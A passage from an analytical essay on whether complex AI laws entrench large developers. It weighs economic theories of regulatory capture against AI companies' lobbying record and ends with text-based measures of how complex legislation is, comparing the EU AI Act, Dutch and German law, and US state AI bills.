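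Vinals Musquera and Brennen's most useful evidence comes from medical devices. The first company to bring a new kind of device to the US market spends about a third longer in the approval process than later entrants, and the delay shrinks when regulators issue objective guidance. This shows that unclear rules slow pioneers, but a pioneer can be a large company as easily as a small one. Their other examples, such as nanomedicine and uncertainty about monetary policy, are further from AI and concern investment and innovation rather than market share.

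AI law has itself created a lot of uncertainty. When the EU and Colorado changed their plans shortly before their deadlines, start-ups that had prepared on time had paid for work they did not yet need, while those that had bet on a delay saved money. Funcas warned in January 2026 that the EU's postponement would create uncertainty and damage the EU's credibility, although it accepted that the extra time would let officials finish the technical standards. Vinals Musquera and Brennen make a similar complaint about President Trump's executive order against "burdensome" state AI laws. The order set up a task force to challenge those laws and threatened some states' broadband funding, which could leave companies unsure which laws will survive.

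But uncertainty and complexity are hard to separate. The start-up in the example hesitates because one of the law's categories has unclear boundaries. Regulators usually clear up such doubts by publishing guidelines, standards and templates, which someone at the start-up has to read. Clarity can also discourage the start-up, which never builds its hiring tool if the regulator confirms that such tools are high-risk. Vinals Musquera and Brennen themselves write that fixed compliance costs, like uncertainty, tend to fall harder on small firms, and they want governments to give those firms tailored help. Their evidence gives good reason to worry about unstable rules, but it doesn't show that instability does more damage than compliance costs in AI markets.

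### The rules Congress never wrote

Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that too little regulation has entrenched large companies. They call the problem "regulatory debt", after "technical debt", the problems that build up when programmers take shortcuts to ship software on time. Developers train models on data from the web, social media and data brokers, and run them on cloud infrastructure. Users reach the models through search engines, browsers, app stores and voice assistants. Ramzanali and Lenhart blame the concentration of these markets on the failure to regulate them. A law that covers only a few frontier developers would leave these markets as they are. They want Congress to create an expert agency that would encourage competition, protect data and require safety tests.

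New companies can face entry costs even in an unregulated market. Suppose a company owns a phone's operating system and makes its own AI assistant the default. A start-up with a slightly better assistant must persuade each user to install it or pay for a prominent place in the app store. These costs burden the start-up as compliance costs would, but the incumbent sets them and may collect the money.

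Cloud computing is the clearest example in AI of an advantage that doesn't come from rules. Amazon has 29 per cent of cloud revenue, Microsoft 20 and Google 13, according to Ramzanali's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* in Issues in Science and Technology. All three also sell AI models, so a start-up may have to rent its computing power from a competitor.

AI Now Institute's *Aggressively weaponizing scaled assets to lock in absolute advantage* describes a similar gap in merger control. Competition authorities had blocked Facebook's purchase of Giphy, and Microsoft's takeover of the games company Activision took two years to clear in Europe. According to the paper, large companies came to see ordinary acquisitions as too risky and secured outside AI assets by other means, while regulators said they were "monitoring". The example is slightly awkward for the argument because the rules existed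 and the companies found a way around them. It suggests that partial rules may change the form of a deal without changing who benefits.

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a US research centre sceptical of antitrust intervention, argues instead that these partnerships often help competition by giving start-ups capital, infrastructure and distribution (ICLE, 2025). It also says that AI markets show robust entry and falling prices. OpenAI's history supports both sides. It led Google in chatbots by 2023 without owning a search engine, cloud or app store, but it did so with Microsoft's money.

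Rules for platforms also cost money to obey. *EU Export of Regulatory Overreach*, from ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, criticises laws modelled on the EU's Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on the largest platforms. It predicts that such laws will hinder business expansion and, in countries with weaker institutions, risk regulatory capture. The risk of capture matters less for the EU and the US.

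The hardest objection to Ramzanali and Lenhart's argument is that nobody can observe what search or cloud computing would look like if Congress had acted. Both markets have large economies of scale and might have become concentrated anyway, for the reasons Vipra and Korinek give in discussing AI models.

### How rules can help a newcomer

A law may also save a newcomer money. If the law costs a firm C but saves it S in other fixed costs, the law multiplies n + 1 by √(F/(F + C − S)), so the market has room for more firms whenever S is larger than C.

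Replacing many national laws with a single one could save companies money, depending on what would have happened otherwise. If the 27 EU member states had no plans to regulate hiring software, a single EU law adds a cost and replaces nothing. The case for a saving is stronger in the US, where states have already passed laws that a federal one could replace. Funcas also argues that applying the AI Act promptly would give European start-ups a stable home market in which to grow before foreign competitors fully adapt. That head start is doubtful because a large foreign company with hundreds of lawyers may adapt sooner than a local firm with none.

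Regulation may also save a newcomer money by giving buyers a reason to trust it. Suppose an employer is choosing between a hiring tool from a famous company and one from a start-up. A faulty tool would cost the employer €40,000 in complaints and repeated recruitment. The employer puts the chance of a fault at 5 per cent for the famous company and 25 per cent for the start-up, so the expected losses are €2,000 and €10,000. The start-up has to charge €8,000 less to win the sale. If an official assessment persuades the employer that the start-up's chance of a fault is only 10 per cent, the discount falls to €2,000 and the start-up can charge €6,000 more. The famous company gains nothing, because the employer already trusted it.

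At that rate, a compliance bill of €600,000 would pay for itself after 100 customers, but a start-up with ten customers would lose money. There is little evidence that rules increase trust this much. Vinals Musquera and Brennen mention research that links some privacy laws to small gains in consumer trust. Employers may also still prefer a familiar name when every product carries the same mark.

The best argument that the AI Act helps application developers is Article 53, which requires model makers to give them documentation. The European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* includes a standard form for it. The documentation matters most to small firms, because a bank that buys millions of euros' worth of AI services can demand answers from a model maker in its contract, and a ten-person start-up usually can't. Suppose the start-up spends €1 million on its product, including €200,000 on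 finding out how the underlying model behaves, and the documentation cuts that €200,000 to €50,000. F falls to €0.85 million, the factor is 1.085, and the market has room for 9.8 firms instead of nine.

A sceptic would answer that the start-up needs much of this information only because the Act makes it document its own product. To that extent, Article 53 relieves part of a burden that the Act created. A model maker can also avoid the duty by keeping a model out of Europe, which would leave the start-up without the model or its documentation. Makers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so a start-up that built on one of them may still be waiting for the documentation.

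## Whether large developers seek complex rules

If complex rules protect the largest AI companies, those companies have a reason to ask for them. Critics call this regulatory capture, and they accuse OpenAI and Anthropic of it most often. Economists who studied oil, trucking and banking developed the underlying theory decades ago. It predicts what a company that wants protection will lobby for, and AI developers have now lobbied on enough laws to compare their record with that prediction.

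### Stigler's theory

Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His leading example was the US system of oil import quotas, which cost consumers $5 billion or more a year. Refiners would have been as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, but Stigler argued that they wanted quotas because they would have had to share the cash with every new refiner it attracted. He concluded that any industry with enough political power will try to control who can enter. The US airline regulator, for example, had not let in any new trunk carriers since its creation in 1938.

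He also tested the theory on the weight limits that US states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways competed with trucks mainly on short hauls, so he expected stricter limits in states where rail journeys were short. He expected looser limits where many farmers owned trucks and where the roads were good. All three predictions held, and the three factors explained about half of the variation between states for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

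Stigler's paper fits badly with the charge that large AI companies seek complex rules to entrench themselves. He argued that small firms have more influence in a regulated industry than in an unregulated one, because politicians listen to them. When the government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, and the largest 3.8 per cent. AI laws that go easier on small firms follow the same pattern. His examples are also simple rules, such as quotas, licences and weight limits, and his theory doesn't require complex ones.

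Later economists have qualified Stigler's conclusion. A critic in ProMarket calls his most famous line a clear overstatement. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a milder version by Sam Peltzman, a fellow Chicago economist, in which even a rule that improves health or safety can favour large firms. For example, established companies can bear the cost of the tests required for new drugs far more easily than small innovators can. By Peltzman's reasoning, AI rules could protect large developers that did not seek them.

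### When a costly rule pays

A rule usually raises the large company's costs too. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) shows when the company still gains. It models a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors that take the price as given. When a rule raises the small firms' costs, they sell less and the price rises. The dominant firm gains if the price it can get for its existing output rises by more than its own average cost. This is a sufficient condition, so the firm may also gain in some other cases by changing how much it sells.

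Suppose one dominant company and 25 small ones sell software that sorts CVs. Buyers would take 120,000 licences a year if licences were free, and 1,000 fewer for every euro added to the price. Each licence costs the dominant company €20 to supply. The small firms together offer 1,000 more licences for every euro the price rises above €20.

1. Without a rule, the dominant company does best by selling 50,000 licences at €45, which earns it €1.25 million. The small firms sell 25,000.
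2. A new rule requires human checks on the software's decisions, which cost the small firms €10 per licence. If the dominant company kept selling 50,000, the price would now be €50, a rise of €5.
3. If the checks cost the dominant company only €2 per licence, it sells 53,000 at €48.50 and earns about €1.40 million. The rule has made it richer.
4. If the checks cost it €8 per licence, it earns about €1.10 million and would have been better off without the rule. It breaks even at €5.

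Fixed costs work differently, and they are what most critics of AI laws worry about. The price depends on what it costs a small firm to supply one more licence, and an annual report does not change that. Suppose every company must write a report that costs €7,000 a year. If all 25 small firms stay, the price remains €45 and the dominant company loses €7,000. If the small firms were only just breaking even, about ten leave, the price rises to €51.25, and the dominant company earns €1.56 million, over €300,000 more than before the rule.

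A fixed cost is therefore worth lobbying for only if it drives competitors out or keeps new ones from starting. That is plausible for hiring software but much less so for frontier models, where compliance costs little compared with training. However, frontier developers also sell products such as coding tools, and could gain if rules reduced the number of start-ups competing with those products.

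Salop and Scheffman also argue that a rule that raises every company's costs equally can raise every company's profits, if barriers to entry already protect the industry and its customers will pay almost any price. An industry can therefore want a rule that harms none of its companies.

### Moral allies and difficult arguments

In *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Bruce Yandle, an economist who ran the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission, explained how such rules win public support. His example was laws that close bars on Sundays, which Baptists support on moral grounds and bootleggers support because they remove the competition for a day. In the AI version, people who fear catastrophe are the Baptists and frontier developers are the bootleggers. The law could still be a good one, since Sunday drinking may do harm regardless of who profits from the ban.

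In Yandle's account, regulators prefer simple rules because a single rule for everybody leaves them fewer decisions to get wrong and is easier to enforce. Uniform rules are also the hardest on small firms, because sparing those firms takes thresholds, definitions and exceptions. Some of the complexity of AI law exists to help small firms, so a shorter law could well entrench incumbents more.

Hakenes and Schnabel (2013), in *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication*, do give complexity a central role. They wanted to explain why bank regulators failed to prevent the 2008 financial crisis, and their model works as follows:

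1. A bank is either safe or risky, and only the bank knows which. The regulator wants to tighten the rules for risky banks alone.
2. The bank searches for arguments that it is safe and shows the regulator only a favourable one. A risky bank can find such arguments too, but has to search longer, so it gives up more often.
3. The regulator therefore accepts only arguments that are hard to produce. In their numerical example, half of all banks are safe. If the regulator accepted any argument at all, hearing one would raise the probability that the bank is safe only to 51.5 per cent. Accepting only fairly complex arguments raises it to the 60 per cent the regulator needs.
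4. Some regulators cannot follow arguments that complex. Admitting it would damage their careers, so they approve the bank.

The more sophisticated a bank is, the more often it talks its way out of rules. This leaves risky banks with too little regulation rather than placing a heavy burden on entrants. A large company could still gain an advantage if it can talk its way out of a rule and a small competitor can't.

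Hakenes and Schnabel give the best evidence that large firms sometimes ask for complex rules, a real example from banking. In the 1990s the banking lobby argued that fixed capital ratios, which limit how much a bank can borrow, lagged behind the banks' own methods of managing risk. Regulators moved to rules that relied on the banks' internal models, and under those rules banks reduced their capital to as little as 2 per cent of assets. The complex rules suited the banks because they required less capital. Even in banking, regulatory capture may not be the main cause of complexity. In a dissertation on international banking rules, Traut judges the existing capture explanations insufficient and instead examines the costs and benefits for the states that negotiate the rules.

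Complexity could thus help a large AI developer in several ways, and they lead to different lobbying.

| How complexity helps | What the company would ask for | Effect on the company's own burden |
|---|---|---|
| It burdens rivals | Detailed duties for everyone, approval before release, few exemptions | Heavier, but less so than for rivals |
| It hides carve-outs | Narrow definitions, high thresholds, special exceptions | Lighter |
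| It makes officials depend on industry experts | Technical standards and tests that companies help to design | Usually lighter |

The popular accusation concerns the top row, and it is the only one in which a large developer wants a more demanding law.

### What the companies asked for

The best support for the accusation that large developers seek complex rules dates from 2023, when Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both publicly supported approval regulation, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that favours the idea. Under such a system, a company may not sell a model until a regulator has accepted its evidence that the model is safe, as happens with new aircraft. Approval can take a long time, so it could hurt a competitor far more than paperwork would. But the scheme in *Certified Safe* covers only models above a large computing threshold, which few developers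 are likely to reach, according to the report.

In Brussels, large companies lobbied for lighter obligations under the AI Act. Experts interviewed by Wei, Ezell and colleagues for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024) described efforts to widen the act's open-source exemption and to raise the computing threshold that defines the most advanced models. One expert also described attempts to shift duties from the makers of general-purpose models to the firms that deploy them, which would have moved costs from frontier developers to their customers, many of them small. Incumbents were not alone in seeking exemptions. The French start-up Mistral lobbied for one through Cédric O, a former senior French official who had become a co-founder.

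California's SB 1047 was a harder test of whether large developers want regulation, because it dealt directly with frontier models. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes its requirements as baseline documentation and review for the largest companies and a very narrow class of models. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz all opposed the bill. OpenAI wrote to the bill's author in August 2024, arguing that the federal government should set such rules. Anthropic asked for amendments that weakened the bill, then told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. He vetoed it in September 2024.

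These companies evidently did not expect a law on frontier models to protect them. Their accusers could reply that SB 1047 burdened large companies without giving them an advantage, because it spared start-ups, and that the same companies might have welcomed a law that covered everyone. That is possible, but it would mean that laws aimed only at the largest developers are a poor tool for capture.

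SB 53, the lighter law that California passed a year later, divided the companies differently. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked the governor to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. This would have made compliance simpler by reducing the number of separate rules OpenAI had to follow. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to sign the code, while Meta had refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty.

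The loudest opposition to New York's RAISE Act came from investors. Andreessen Horowitz and others argued against the bill on behalf of start-ups. A political fund backed by the firm and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose the Act's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target. The fund's backers pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies", according to *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026).

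The companies have also disagreed about whether Congress should override state laws. OpenAI asked the White House for relief from them in March 2025, while Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws that June. *Big AI subsidizes the Left* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion piece, accuses Anthropic of encouraging tough state laws that smaller firms can't afford to follow. When President Trump's administration drafted an order against state AI laws in late 2025, The American Prospect's *Big Tech Poised to Win Immunity Shield From State AI Regulation* (2025) presented the order as a gift to large companies. Critics have described both keeping and removing state laws as a favour to incumbents. Both can be right, because the companies differ, but the theory that incumbents benefit is hard to test if either outcome counts as support for it.

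### What insiders and news reports suggest

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. Most interviewees worried that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two doubted it. One thought AI companies had not yet made enough money to be trying to protect their position. The other said regulatory barriers hardly matter "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Most interviewees did not think companies had captured US AI policy at that point.

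One former congressional staffer said, in an account closer to Salop and Scheffman's, that large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new spending while their competitors have to catch up. The same person said that companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", where they have the data and officials lose, as regulators do in Hakenes and Schnabel's model. Citing press reports, Wei and colleagues add that many companies support regulation in public but are much less supportive in private.

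The interviews took place before any of the US frontier laws passed, and the sample is small. Wei and colleagues chose people partly through referrals and excluded current employees of companies that develop general-purpose models, so nobody in the sample had taken part in a developer's recent decisions. Still, many of the interviewees had reason to be suspicious of the industry, and most of them did not suspect it of seeking barriers to entry.

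Birhane and colleagues found a similar pattern in news reports. They counted 249 instances of capture mechanisms in 100 articles, using a list of 27 mechanisms such as lobbying, funding research and contesting how existing laws apply. The most common accompanying arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires regulatory restraint. They acknowledge that the count does not measure how much capture occurs, and it also depends on what journalists chose to report. But "red tape" is a complaint about complexity, and large companies and their allies use it to argue for fewer rules.

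Accusations of regulatory capture can also be a form of lobbying, since an investor who wants lighter rules gains if legislators come to see every safety bill as OpenAI's attempt to entrench itself. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some of these accusations, and cite the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz among their examples.

### The quarrel of September 2026

The argument became much more prominent in late summer 2026. In August the investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". His co-panellist David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called this hubristic and repeated his charge that Anthropic uses fear to obtain favourable rules, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Baker's account was hearsay,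 and Amodei responded to it on X.

In September Amodei published an essay proposing that the leading companies slow down together, with outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, working inside their offices to verify the slowdown. He asked Congress to require transparency and independent audits. Because of antitrust law, he also wanted the government to mediate or permit the companies' talks. Within a day, Altman committed OpenAI to giving evaluators the same access. Sacks told them to stop pretending they needed an exemption from antitrust law to "form a cartel".

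The columnist Erick Erickson supported Sacks in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). He noted that Amodei asked for audits in his essay, which are a fixed cost, but did not mention product liability, which grows with the harm a product does. A self-interested company would choose audits over liability. He also pointed out that Anthropic investors, including Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, fund groups that campaign for AI safety. In Yandle's terms, the bootleggers are paying the Baptists. But Tallinn was funding such work years before Anthropic existed, which suggests that his worry about AI led to the investment.

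Erickson is less convincing about who would be harmed. He expects a federal approval process based on model size to admit Anthropic and shut out start-ups, but most start-ups' models would be too small to need approval. He considers Meta the most exposed competitor because it gives away models that rival Anthropic's. Meta could pay for any audit, so it would be harmed only if the process refused to approve models with public weights. Amodei's demands for transparency and auditing do not include such a refusal.

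The joint slowdown is a stronger reason for concern. If a few companies agree to spend less on racing each other and the government stops others from overtaking them, those companies could all become more profitable, as in Salop and Scheffman's case of an industry already protected by entry barriers. This danger comes from the agreement and the antitrust exemption, whether the accompanying rules are simple or complex.

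Other critics also objected to the companies' role in making the rules, but disagreed about whether to call it regulatory capture. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, rejects the term because it implies taking over rules that somebody else made, whereas big business is "the father of the regulations". The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* makes the related claim that legislators lack expertise, so they turn to the companies they mean to regulate, and incumbents often end up writing the rules. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but objects to letting Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

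Zephyr Teachout, a law professor, goes furthest. In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (The Capitol Forum, 2026), she argues that the companies want to escape ordinary law altogether through antitrust immunity, a regulator that handles only AI, and federal preemption of state laws. She writes that new regulatory regimes are "far easier to control than old ones". Because she worries about companies controlling the enforcer, she wants enforcement spread across state attorneys general, private lawsuits and existing agencies, along with additional safety laws.

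These meanings lead to conflicting remedies. A single federal regulator would spare a start-up from tracking 50 sets of rules, but it would also give large companies one office to influence. Teachout's system is much harder to capture, but a start-up would face the patchwork of rules and the lawsuits that its lobbyists fear most. Anyone who uses "capture" as an argument against complex rules has to explain why OpenAI would find one simple regime harder to influence.

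### Anthropic's draft bill

In October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people (Politico, quoted in Merchant, 2026, *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*). The harm would have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Politico noted that the language mirrors California's SB 53, which already applies to Anthropic.

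The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that Anthropic's bill would require the government to convince a court of the risk. The bill would not require outside evaluators to have a licence, and it would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

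A company trying to burden its rivals is unlikely to have written this bill. It omits the approval process that Amodei supported in 2023, and its standard for blocking a model is so high that the power would seldom be used. The bill better fits the other kinds of capture, in which a company drafts a weak rule to avoid a stronger one. It also fits a sincere belief that the government should intervene only to prevent a catastrophe. Merchant considers that reading and dismisses the bill as "a bad joke".

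### How much lobbying can reveal

A company's lobbying is evidence about its motives only if a different motive would have led it to lobby differently. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer initially sees a 50 per cent chance that a large developer wants rules as a barrier to competitors. Suppose also that a company that wants a barrier would oppose a bill like SB 1047 30 per cent of the time, and one that simply dislikes costs would oppose it 90 per cent of the time. If the company opposes the bill, the probability that it wants a barrier falls to 25 per cent. But if it asks for one federal law to replace the states' laws, and 90 per cent of companies of either type would do the same, the probability stays at 50 per cent. Most of the record since 2023 consists of requests like this, for lighter or more uniform rules.

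Stronger evidence would be a large developer lobbying to remove an exemption for small firms, or to require a certificate that only its own products hold. The companies' positions on the EU and state laws contain nothing that clear. Private lobbying could differ, although the press reports that Wei and colleagues cite describe companies resisting rules in private.

Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 comes closest to a large developer seeking complex rules. The company had published a safety framework since 2023, so a law requiring every large developer to publish one cost it little and made competitors catch up, much as the congressional staffer described. But Anthropic would have gained almost no market advantage, because neither Google nor Meta will leave the business over the cost of publishing a framework.

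## How complex AI laws are, by the measures available

If compliance works as an entry fee, AI laws should be hard to read and apply, and the harder ones should cost firms more. People who blame chip prices for entrenchment can accept both points and still think they matter little for frontier models. Those who blame uncertainty expect vague wording to do more harm than long texts. Critics of regulatory capture expect exceptions and technical definitions that few outsiders can follow. Researchers have several ways to score legal texts that can test some of these expectations, but they have mostly applied them to other kinds of law.

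### How to score a law

In 2014 Katz and Bommarito developed a scoring system for the US Code, the official collection of federal statutes. They started from the effort a reader needs to decide whether she is complying with the law. She has to find the right provision, understand its words and follow its references to other provisions. The system therefore measures three things:

- **Structure.** A law is like a tree, in which chapters branch into sections and sections into paragraphs. Katz and Bommarito count these elements and measure how deep they lie on average.
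- **Language.** They count the words, measure their average length and calculate the variety of the vocabulary, known as word entropy.
- **Interdependence.** They count the citations within a law and between laws. For each law they also subtract the citations it receives from the citations it makes.

To combine these, they rank all the laws on one measure from each group and average the three ranks. A law that comes first for size, fourth for entropy and tenth for citations has an average rank of 5.

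The result shows only that one law is more complex than another, not that either is too complex. The equal weights are also arbitrary, as van den Belt and Prakken point out in *Measuring the Complexity of Dutch Legislation*. They add that two of the features counted as complexity may sometimes make a law simpler, since a deep hierarchy of headings can help readers find their way and a citation can replace a page of repeated text.

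### Two measures on one sentence

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep checking them after sale. One of its sentences has 12 words, counting "post-market" as one: "The post-market monitoring system shall be based on a post-market monitoring plan."

Word entropy measures how hard it is to guess a word drawn at random from a text. If a word makes up a share p of the text, it contributes −p × log₂(p), and the entropy is the sum of these contributions, in bits.

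1. The sentence has ten different words. "Post-market" and "monitoring" appear twice and the other eight once.
2. Each of the eight has a share of 1/12 and contributes 0.299 bits, which makes 2.39 in total.
3. Each of the two repeated words has a share of 1/6 and contributes 0.431 bits, which makes 0.86 in total.
4. The entropy is 3.25 bits. If all 12 words were different, it would be 3.58.

The Flesch reading-ease score uses the length of sentences and words instead. Han, Ceross and Bergmann (2024) give the formula in *The Use of Readability Metrics in Legal Text*:

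206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Most texts score between 0 and 100, and a higher score means an easier text. The sentence from Article 72 has 23 syllables, or 1.917 per word, so it scores 206.835 − 12.18 − 162.15 = 32.5, which counts as difficult. If each "post-market" counts as two words, the same sentence scores 53.6.

A plainer version might read, "The seller must have a plan for watching the system once it is on sale." It is far easier to read, scoring 90 on the Flesch scale. But its entropy is 3.77 bits, higher than the original's, because it is longer and repeats words less. The two measures therefore rank the versions in opposite order of complexity. Neither measures the main burden of the rule, which is writing the plan and carrying it out. The plain version also loses some legal precision, since the Act defines "provider" and a seller may be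 someone else.

### Dutch, German and EU law

Van den Belt and Prakken applied the Katz and Bommarito system to 1,120 Dutch acts totalling 6.7 million words. The code of civil procedure for non-digital cases ranked as the most complex, followed by the acts on environmental management, telecommunications, bankruptcy and electricity. That ranking is plausible but mostly reflects size. The number of elements in an act had a correlation of 0.98 with its word count, 0.93 with its entropy and 0.92 with its citations. Only a few measures, including the Flesch score, were nearly independent of size.

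Van den Belt and Prakken therefore replaced entropy with the Flesch score in the size-adjusted ranking. Oddly, second place went to an act that divides the Wadden Sea, a shallow coastal sea, among municipalities. The worst Flesch score, −58, belongs to an act that divides the same sea among provinces and contains sentences of about 356 words. Few businesses are likely to need either act.

Waltl and Matthes scored 3,553 German laws and regulations in *Comparison of Law Texts*, using nine measures similar to Katz and Bommarito's. On a German version of the Flesch scale, the Civil Code scored 39 and the Banking Act 9. They also counted vague words such as "appropriate", which Katz and Bommarito had not done, and found an average of about 16 per 1,000 words. Some vagueness is unavoidable. German law requires a driver to wait for an adequate time after an accident, and no legislator could set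 the number of minutes for every accident in advance.

US and German federal statutes each contained more than 1.5 times as many words in 2018 as in 1994, according to *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (2020).

*Has Complexity of EU Law Increased?* measures a little over 1,700 EU directives and regulations from 1990 to 2024 on eight metrics: a readability index and counts of articles, recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), references, words, nouns, verbs and adjectives. All seven counts rose, though not steadily, but the readability index did not. The counts are not fully independent, since a longer law will normally have more nouns, verbs and adjectives. The study therefore shows that EU laws have become longer and refer to more other laws, but not that their sentences have become harder to read.

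The researchers found laws by snowball sampling, starting with some laws and following their links to others. This may favour laws that other laws cite often, so the sample may not represent EU law as a whole.

Readability indices also have problems. *Assessing the Readability of Policy Documents on the Digital Single Market* (2021) reports that EU texts on digital markets had become slightly easier to read but still needed a school grade level of about thirty, which taken literally means thirty years of schooling. Han and colleagues note that most such indices were designed for children's education. Of the 34 studies they reviewed, 73.5 per cent dealt with consent forms, such as those that patients sign. EU laws often split one long sentence into a lettered list. An index may count the whole list as a single long sentence, even though the layout makes it easier to follow.

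### The AI Act compared with other laws

*Structural Asymmetries in the EU AI Act*, a paper in an open repository that does not review submissions, counts 113 articles and 59,306 words of legal body text. The number of articles matches the Act as published in 2024. The word count depends on whether one includes the Act's 180 recitals and 13 annexes, and amendments in July 2026 have since changed the text.

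If the count is right, the AI Act is about ten times as long as the average Dutch act and about a quarter as long as the longest Dutch act, which covers financial supervision. Someone reading 240 words a minute would finish the body text in just over four hours. Reading the law therefore costs a firm much less than deciding how it applies and doing what it requires.

The same paper maps the references between articles. Article 5, which lists the banned practices, is the main hub, and Article 74, on how authorities supervise the market, connects parts of the Act that have few other links between them. Neither finding is much evidence of the burden on firms, because most companies need Article 5 only to confirm that they do nothing it bans, and Article 74 mainly covers the authorities' powers. The paper also finds many more words that signal obligations than rights. Its early comparison with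 previous EU digital laws suggests that obligations have become denser, although the paper notes that differences in language between the texts need more checking.

The GDPR has 99 articles, 173 recitals and no annexes. It takes up 88 pages of the EU's Official Journal, compared with 144 for the AI Act as first published. But the GDPR applies to almost any organisation that handles personal data, while most of the AI Act applies to a minority of firms. A company that sells a simple chatbot may have to meet only the disclosure and AI literacy duties, once it has established that its product is not high-risk.

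The American frontier laws are far shorter than the EU AI Act, and by that measure simpler. SB 53 and the RAISE Act each run to thousands of words rather than tens of thousands, largely because they regulate only the largest developers and don't have to sort every use of AI into tiers. Illinois's law is similar in scope. The EU AI Act also applies to start-ups.

### Counting state laws

Counts of state AI bills vary widely because they measure different things. The National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL) tracked over 1,200 bills in the 2025 sessions. An NCSL official told an Arizona committee that roughly 45 states adopted or enacted AI measures that year (Citizen Portal's *NCSL policy associate briefs Arizona committee on surge of state AI laws*). The NCSL classed 589 of the 2025 bills as focused on the private sector, up from 86 in 2023 (IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI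 legislative session*, 2026). The University of Florida's *Mapping State AI Regulation in 2025* sorted the year's bills by theme and found that the most common was government use of AI, with 223 bills.

MultiState, which tracks state legislation, counted 1,136 AI-related bills in 2025, of which 136 passed. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026) finds that only 26 of those directly regulated AI companies, and disputes the White House's description of a chaotic patchwork. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* uses a narrower definition, covering bills that could affect private developers or deployers.

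| Who counted, for 2025 | What they counted | Bills introduced | Bills passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSL | All AI bills | Over 1,200 | Measures in roughly 45 states |
| MultiState | All AI-related bills | 1,136 | 136, of which 26 directly regulate AI companies |
| Future of Privacy Forum | Bills that could affect private developers or deployers | 210 | 20 |

Bill counts also overstate the growth in law. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* puts the 2024 total at over 600 bills, nearly 100 of them enacted. The number of bills therefore nearly doubled in a year, while the number of new laws rose by about 40 per cent.

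By 20 March 2026, the NCSL's tracker had listed over 800 AI bills in 44 states and Washington, D.C., according to Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026). Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) counts more than 1,500 for the session. The shift towards narrower bills is clearest for companion chatbots. Two states passed laws on them in 2025, and 14 passed such laws or similar ones in the first half of 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

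### Complexity, stringency and uncertainty

A short rule can cost more to apply than a long one. Suppose one state requires hiring software to be "reasonably accurate" and adds nothing else, while another takes three pages to specify a test dataset, a pass mark of 90 per cent and a reporting form. The second rule is more complex by any count of words, elements or citations. But a start-up in the second state can run the test to find out whether it complies, while one in the first must pay a lawyer to guess what a court would accept. If courts in the first state would also settle on 90 per cent, the two rules are equally stringent, and the first is more expensive only because it is uncertain.

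AI laws contain both short rules that are vague and longer rules that are more precise. The EU's duty to support AI literacy among staff takes only a few lines, but each firm has to judge how much training is enough. Illinois's rule on incident reports, with its separate deadline for emergencies, is more elaborate but leaves less doubt about when to report.

The three properties can also move in different directions when a law changes.

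| Change | Complexity | Stringency | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators replace a detailed licensing scheme with a total ban | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Legislators exempt some open-source models from documentation duties | Rises | Falls | Little change |
| Legislators postpone a deadline shortly before it arrives | Little change | Falls for a while | Rises |
| A regulator publishes detailed guidance | Rises | Little change | Falls |

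The third row describes the 2026 change to the EU's high-risk duties. A new date alters only a few words, so no text metric would pick it up.

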